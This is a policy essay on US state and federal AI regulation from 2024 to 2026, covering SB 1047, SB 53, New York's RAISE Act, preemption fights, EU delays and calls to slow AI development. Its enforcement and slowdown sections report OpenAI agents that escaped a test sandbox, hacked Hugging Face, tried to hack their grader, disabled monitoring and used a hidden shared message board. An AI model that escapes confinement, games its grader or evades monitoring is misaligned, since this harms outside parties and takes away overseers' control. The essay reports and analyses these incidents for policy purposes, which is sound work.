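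In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) replied that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. This understates the bill, which also required audits and obliged developers to withhold a dangerous model. Later laws left out both requirements, among others.

### The expert report and Senate Bill 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Its three leaders were Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on the marginal-risk paper, was one of the lead writers.

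Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and tests, that outsiders be able to check those claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that developers report serious incidents. It warned against basing thresholds on compute alone. It also found that evidence of dangerous capabilities had grown since the veto. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because tobacco companies had known that smoking was harmful long before the public did. The comparison supports disclosure particularly well, since the case for disclosure does not depend on knowing how dangerous the product is.

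In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote Senate Bill 53, a smaller bill he already had before the legislature, around these recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new version as an application of the report's "trust, but verify" approach. An analysis for the California Legislature called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Anthropic endorsed it outright. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

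California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but not the computing used to run the model for users afterwards. The strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI.

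A developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives legal force to the kind of promise that 16 companies made in Seoul. But the company still writes the framework and can loosen it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The changes included removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, so it reflects the report's "trust" much more than its "verify".

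Late amendments also narrowed the new whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticised this in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower statute still protects an engineer on another team who reports a breach of the law. The gap matters most when something is dangerous but legal, which will often be the case because the new law prohibits so little.

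### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version it passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some cheaper models that developers had trained to imitate a frontier model, which partly addressed Newsom's complaint about small models.

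Governor Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

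Most of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies SB 53, but New York kept or added several stricter rules. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and charge large developers for its costs. These developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is a form of registration, the milder of the two options in Altman's 2023 written testimony. The law gives the office no power to refuse a company because its model is dangerous.

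The table traces the main provisions through the four texts.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus some imitations | As SB 53 | Survived, with changes |
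| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | Disappeared |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | Disappeared |
| Independent audits | Yearly | Company describes its use of outside assessors | No | As SB 53 | Weakened |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, fewer kinds of incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, same incidents as SB 53 | Weakened |
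| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, some advisers | Employees who handle safety risks | No | No | Weakened |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No | No | Disappeared |
| New public body | Board of Frontier Models | No | No | Office in the financial regulator | Survived only in New York |
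| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | No | Yes | New |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | No | No | Survived in California |

Governors in both states accepted disclosure requirements but rejected a legal limit on releasing models. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Illinois has since passed a third law on safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026, while the federal government was trying to displace state AI laws altogether.

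### Enforcement up to November 2026

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). A case like this would test whether the law can hold companies to safety frameworks they write themselves, because a company can word its framework vaguely enough to make a breach hard to prove.

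A more serious test of SB 53 came in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment during an evaluation and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. California officials said the incident fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho.

The law's wording makes that conclusion plausible. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

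SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack within 72 hours, if the model was large enough. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act as passed had nearly the same wording, but the amendments replaced it with California's narrower definition. Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047. OpenAI announced the hack on its own, but the state then had to ask for the details.

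Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. Bonta alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

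Bonta relied on California's law against unfair and unlawful business practices and called OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

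Supporters of regulatory restraint can point out that the state used older and broader law when an AI agent attacked another company, as Italy did in 2023. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and Bonta's complaint about missing information supports wider reporting duties. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That comes closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident than the Hugging Face hack did, but the state would still have to show that the agents had used deception and that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

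## Deregulation and the fight over state laws, January 2025 to June 2026

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so AI companies no longer had to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the federal government. Three days later he signed a new order telling officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The administration then tried to extend this policy of regulatory restraint to the states, with much less success.

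### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to other governments on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. He said that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four main points:

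- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool for censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them.

Vance also complained about European law, including the cost to small firms of complying with the GDPR. He said that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

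He then repeated the argument about regulatory capture. He said the people who demand the most aggressive regulation often already lead the market, so governments should ask whether a proposed safety rule serves the public or the company requesting it. This is sensible advice, but it also applies when market leaders request less regulation, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did a month later in their comments on the action plan.

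R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting the precautionary principle in favour of permissionless innovation. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". Fox News reported that the United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration on open, ethical and safe AI, which 60 other countries signed. Both had signed a warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley fifteen months earlier.

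### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the plan is only advisory. But Trump signed three executive orders the same day that are binding on federal agencies. They covered "woke AI" in government, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

The administration wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", at either state or federal level. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives officials these tasks, among others:

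- find and repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI;
- limit AI-related funding to a state if its AI rules may make the money less effective;
- examine whether state AI laws interfere with the work of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC);
- review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, and seek to change past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

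The last task goes beyond regulatory restraint, which relies on existing law to deal with most harms. The Federal Trade Commission enforces much of that law, so if officials also enforce it less, the argument for waiting weakens.

The administration promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define the term. A policy analyst at Consumer Reports objected that states could not tell which funds they might lose, according to TechTarget. Lawyers quoted by CFO Dive said companies faced a problem too, because the states' laws remained in force and were the most far-reaching in the country.

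The plan did support some safety work. The administration acknowledged that people do not understand the inner workings of frontier models well, and proposed research on interpreting and controlling them. It also kept a role for the government's AI safety institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The safety camp got research and government testing, but no new duties for developers.

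Trump approved some rules on AI despite his push for deregulation. In May 2025 he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. His order on "woke AI" also set new conditions for companies that wanted to sell AI models to the government.

### Requests from industry and civil society

The White House had asked the public for suggestions between 6 February and 15 March 2025, and published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study, analysed them before the plan appeared.

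They read 45 responses closely. These came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital firms and associations, six industry associations, three companies in other industries, and 11 academic bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also had an AI model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort the full set by type of author and by up to two of six "worldviews":

- accelerationists;
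- advocates of responsible AI;
- supporters of open AI;
- safety advocates;
- supporters of AI in the public interest;
- national security hawks.

In an initial test, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of author about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85%.

The model discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. After some corrections by hand, 16 responses from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society" remained. The last category contains 97% of the total and is too broad to represent a single point of view. It includes private individuals, charities and universities, but also trade associations, local governments and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

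The sorting has other weaknesses. Two models can agree and both be wrong. Carvão and other colleagues later warned in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial models' scores for AI policies vary with the prompt. One discarded comment said AI had "no place in the future of America", which is a clear opinion even if it is a vague policy proposal. The close reading is better evidence, but it covers only the 45 organisations that Carvão and colleagues chose.

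Even organisations within the industry disagreed with one another. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly wanted speed and fewer obstacles. IBM and Microsoft emphasised public trust more, but preferred voluntary standards to compulsory audits. Venture capital firms were the most opposed to regulation, and True Ventures called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic was the main exception, because it wanted the government to require safety tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks.

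Among advocacy groups, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable bias audits, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted agencies to consult the public before buying AI systems. IAPP found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded were worried that AI companies infringe copyright. Some respondents called for a halt to AI development.

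IAPP compared the finished plan with the 755 responses from organisations. The table below combines IAPP's findings, those of Carvão and colleagues, and the text of the plan.

| Request | Some of those who made it | Treatment in the plan | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer federal rules | OpenAI, venture capital firms | Agencies look for rules to repeal | Close |
| More power and infrastructure for data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic | Grid investment and faster permits | Close |
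| Support for open models | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare | Government encourages them; developers decide what to release | Close |
| AI education and training | Universities, Amazon, Google | Several programmes | Close |
| Federal preemption of state laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms | Pressure through funding, but no preemption | Partial |
| Compulsory tests for national security risks | Anthropic | Government evaluations, but no duty on developers | Partial |
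| Bias audits and redress | Leadership Conference and other advocacy groups | No such requirement | None |
| Protection of copyright | Most individuals, many organisations | Not mentioned | None |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Not mentioned | None |

Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as the industry's "dream". But the administration also had some priorities of its own, such as action against "woke AI", which few organisations had asked for. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, complained that the order on it was ambiguous. More than 90 organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, had launched a competing "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the administration released its plan. They called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry", according to AI Now Institute's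 *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*.

### How much influence did companies have?

A match between a company's request and a government's decision does not prove that the company caused the decision. Five days after the consultation opened, and more than a month before it closed, Vance said in Paris that the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", so the responses cannot explain the plan's general direction. Companies may also have asked for what they already expected to get.

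Companies could still have had influence earlier or by other routes. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noted in Tech Policy Press' *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive, helped write the plan. Their careers may explain why they agreed with the industry without any company having to persuade them. Another explanation depends less on individuals. Hine and Floridi (2025) argue in *Winning the AI Race?* that the plan continued an existing American strategy of leadership in AI.

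*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts to examine how companies influence AI policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or which issues policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
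| Status, when policymakers defer to prestigious people or companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The requests OpenAI, Google and Meta made in 2025 fit that worry better than the opposite danger, which Vance had warned about.

The interviews show which channels experts consider important, but not how often each one works, so the 15 mentions of agenda-setting do not show that it is twice as powerful as the media. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for research, which would be useful even if companies had less influence than the experts believe.

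Public comments may be one of the weaker channels of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations related to AI. It found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, although earlier researchers had warned that well-resourced companies could gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information. The paper also cites a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

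Ordinary people seem to have little influence through consultations. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States, and found little sign that officials responded to the comments they received. The American case was the 2024 consultation on open weights, which drew only 326 comments, about 74% of them from individuals. The consultation on the action plan drew about 30 times as many, but the administration left individuals' main concern out of the plan.

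Drafts, meeting records, or a provision that changed after a company objected would be better evidence of cause. Politico's reporting on the drafts that RAND staff gave the Biden White House was evidence of this kind. No equally direct evidence exists for most of the 2025 plan.

### The ten-year moratorium

Before the plan appeared, the industry had lost its largest attempt to stop state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, including laws already in force. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

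Senate rules allowed Republicans to pass this kind of bill without Democratic votes only if its provisions concerned the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. On 29 June he agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and people's likenesses unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

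Child-safety groups objected that companies could use this wording to challenge almost any law protecting children. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

The opponents wanted quite different things:

- Safety groups wanted states to be able to require tests and safety plans for frontier models, because Congress had not done so.
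- Ethics and civil rights groups wanted to protect laws against discrimination by automated systems.
- Conservative family and child-protection groups were worried about chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and many of them distrusted large technology companies.
- State officials of both parties did not want to lose their powers. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress in opposition.

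The groups could work together without agreeing on a law, because each only had to want some state to remain free to pass one. Such an alliance is good at blocking a bill, but it may split if someone proposes a federal standard that satisfies only some of its members.

The vote exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed and defeat was certain. Almost no senator would defend this moratorium at that moment, but the vote does not show that the 99 senators who voted to remove it opposed all preemption.

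### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

The usual argument for preemption is that 50 states could create conflicting rules. A developer normally offers the same model across the country, so it must either satisfy the strictest state or maintain several versions. The cost would burden small companies most, and True Ventures warned of a "50-state AI regulatory morass". State laws also raise a democratic objection, since California's rules on how companies train models can affect people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California.

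Supporters of state laws reply that states are acting because Congress has not. States had passed laws on deepfakes, hiring software and frontier models, while most federal proposals did not become law. Without the state laws, supporters argue, there would often be no AI-specific rule. They add that states can test different approaches on a smaller scale, and Congress can copy the ones that work.

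The patchwork argument is strongest when state laws contradict each other or define the same thing differently. It is weaker for frontier models because New York copied most of the final text of its law from California's, and both laws largely exempt start-ups. A company can comply with two similar laws by following the stricter one, although more states could still add different requirements.

Even a serious patchwork of state laws would justify only a common national rule. The moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them with a federal one, so someone who wants consistency can reasonably support preemption and still reject the moratorium. The states reply that Congress has not acted, which explains why they passed their own laws but does not show that those laws are good.

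### The order of 11 December 2025

Republican leaders tried again that autumn and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered onerous. It gave several parts of the government a role:

1. The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department would publish a list of onerous laws.
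3. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider similar conditions for other grants.
4. The FCC would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that overrode state laws.
5. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law that required changes to an AI system's truthful answers conflicted with federal law.
6. White House advisers would draft a law on preemption for Congress.

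The draft law was not supposed to override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. The exception for child safety addressed one of the main objections to the moratorium and could have separated conservative family groups from the rest of the alliance.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal law. It could argue that state AI laws burden trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states. The threat to funding also had limits, because Congress usually sets the conditions for federal grants. The order could still discourage a state from passing a new law, since a legislature may not want to risk a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money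 even if it expects to win. California's SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after the order.

### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, led the effort. Unlike the moratorium, the draft combined preemption of state laws with federal duties for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main provisions.

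The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy them. For example, a state could restrict an employer's use of hiring software, but could not make the developer of the underlying model publish a summary of its training data. The draft would override a California law that requires such summaries, and part of another California law on watermarks.

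The draft would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those laws and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines in nearly the same way as SB 53. They would face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a breach, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

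| Proposal | State laws affected | Duration | Federal rules in their place | Outcome by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws specifically regulating AI | 10 years | None | Senate removed it |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | The same, with exemptions for child safety and likenesses | 5 years | None | Collapsed within two days |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that officials consider onerous | No fixed period | None yet; advisers to draft a law | In force, but cannot cancel state laws |
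| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models | 3 years | Safety plans, audits, whistleblower protection | Open for comment |

Safety groups objected to preempting state laws in exchange for the draft's protections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought its protections, particularly for children and consumers, were too limited to justify preemption.

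Carson's objection is strong on frontier safety. If models develop a new danger during the three years, states could not respond with new rules on development, and Congress might not respond either. The objection is weaker for most everyday harms, including those to children, because of the exemption for use and deployment. The bargain was also mixed for developers, who would get one set of rules in return for higher penalties.

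### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The European Union also moved towards deregulation. In February 2025, the month of Vance's speech, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act.

The Commission's most practical argument was that companies were supposed to follow the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to do so were late. Without them, a small company might pay for expensive legal advice and still get the details wrong. The Commission also wanted to reduce paperwork and help European companies compete, a concern that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had made prominent in a 2024 report.

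Digital rights groups replied that people would have to wait longer for protection against unfair decisions by AI, and that the EU was giving in to pressure from industry and the United States. The United States did apply pressure, but the missing standards were a problem regardless and justified some delay, though not necessarily a long one.

The AI Act amendment containing these new dates came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

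| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

This postponement was milder than the American moratorium would have been. The high-risk duties remained law with a fixed starting date, and the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Companies still had a reason to prepare, unless they expected another postponement.

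Legislators also used the amendment to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). After Grok's users produced millions of sexualised images in a few days, the evidence of harm was hard to dispute, so even a supporter of regulatory restraint could accept a new rule if existing laws had failed to prevent the abuse.

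The ban may work better than many earlier deepfake laws because regulators can act against an app without waiting for a victim to complain. It will still be hard to enforce against small offshore websites.

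## The return of the call to slow down, October 2025 to November 2026

Two and a half years after the 2023 pause letter, no government had stopped companies from training larger models, and the Trump administration was trying to remove many existing rules. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a second appeal in a much shorter text. Less than a year later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also asking for slower development, though none wanted a halt.

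### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every intellectual task. They said the ban should last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop such AI safely and keep it under control.

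This is preemptive restriction, but with a narrower target than in 2023. The pause letter would have stopped any training run beyond GPT-4, whereas under the new ban a company could still build better chatbots or medical software. Nobody can say exactly when a more capable model becomes a superintelligence, and a regulator would have to decide before the company finished training it. Governments would probably use a compute threshold or a test of abilities, both of which have weaknesses.

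The conditions are also hard to apply. The signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how anyone would measure public support. The concerned and sceptical forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 barely changed their minds, so a broad consensus could take decades. Supporters can reply that people should not build something that divides experts so sharply, but they would then have to accept a ban with no foreseeable end.

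The signatories were an unusually mixed group. Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak signed. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, a priest who had advised the Vatican on AI, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but no head of a leading AI company did.

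The statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction, so a populist and a safety researcher could sign for different reasons. A few months earlier, people with different concerns had similarly joined to oppose the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. But they only had to defeat a single bill, while supporters of a ban on superintelligence would have to agree on the details of a new law.

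The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe, or at all, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. As with the 2023 polls, an advocacy group had paid for it, and the question did not mention what people might lose by waiting.

### The Hugging Face incident and a resignation

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small.

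The details that emerged afterwards were in some ways more worrying. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company found this out only after the hack. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

The incident is better evidence about loss of control than the earlier laboratory tests of shutdown, because nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack another company. It is still limited evidence about ordinary use, because the agents were taking a hacking test.

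Until then the federal government had relied on voluntary arrangements. Fortune (2026) reported that in May Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked its text, and that he told reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He later signed a version without a ceremony. A voluntary security review of advanced models began in early August, but its details were still unclear in September.

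Some people in the industry had already begun to suggest slowing down. Anthropic raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in early June, and in late July Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

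The debate reached a much wider public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology might kill everyone before 2030, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

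Coxon had worked at both companies, so he was well placed to describe what his colleagues thought. That experience does not make him a reliable judge of how likely extinction is, and researchers' own estimates vary widely. His charge of carelessness gained some support three weeks later, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

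### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident.

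Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he thought every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

Amodei gave a timeframe for this worry but no probability. For it to come true, agents would have to become more capable while still behaving as badly as those in July. The incident supports the concern about behaviour, and AI's rapid progress makes the gain in capability plausible. Defenders would also have to fall behind, but Amodei himself later wrote that well-directed AI would be among the best defences against dangerous AI. The twelve months end in September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

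He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
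3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. This would in effect be a licensing requirement, well beyond the reporting duties in California and New York. Anthropic had asked for less in 2024, when it persuaded Senator Wiener to weaken SB 1047.

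Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

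| | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Amodei's essay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training beyond GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing; progress would slow |
| For how long | At least six months | Until scientists agree and the public consents | No fixed period; Amodei hoped for an extra year or two |
| Who would act | All key developers, or governments if they refused | Not specified | Anthropic first, then the industry and governments |
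| Who would check | Outside auditors | Not specified | Evaluators working inside the companies |

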